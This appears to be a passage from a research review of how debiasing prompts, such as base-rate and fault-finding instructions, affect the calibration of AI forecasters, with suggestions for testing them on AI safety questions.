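The 38-prompt study is the best experiment on debiasing prompts, but its models were from 2024 and couldn't search for news, so its exact numbers are probably out of date. An instruction to find the base rate might now help more, because a current model can look one up instead of guessing, or it might help less, if the model already does this without being told. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's tournaments, supports the more general finding that wording matters less than the choice of model. It also estimates that good "scaffolding", meaning the search tools and procedures built around a model, improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models.

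The biology study is the most direct evidence on how a base-rate prompt affects recent models, and in that study the prompt helped in some ways and hurt in others. But those models received the correct base rate and had to interpret laboratory results, whereas forecasters of world events usually have to find the base rate themselves.

None of these studies tested a debiasing prompt on AI safety outcomes, such as whether a model will cross a risk threshold or how often it will misbehave after release. Metaculus's tournament included questions about AI among many others. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters that "the world changes slowly most of the time" and that good forecasters favour the status quo. For questions about AI benchmarks, this advice carries the same risk as the scenario training that taught people not to predict too much change.

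The fault-finding prompt looks more promising for safety work, because a model reviewing a safety case or an audit is also judging whether finished work is sound. But most of the software repairs had failed, so almost anything that lowered the estimates would have improved calibration. If most claims in a safety case are correct, the same instruction could make a well-calibrated reviewer underconfident. A developer could test whether the instruction improves calibration by having the model review old safety claims already known to be true or false, with and without it.
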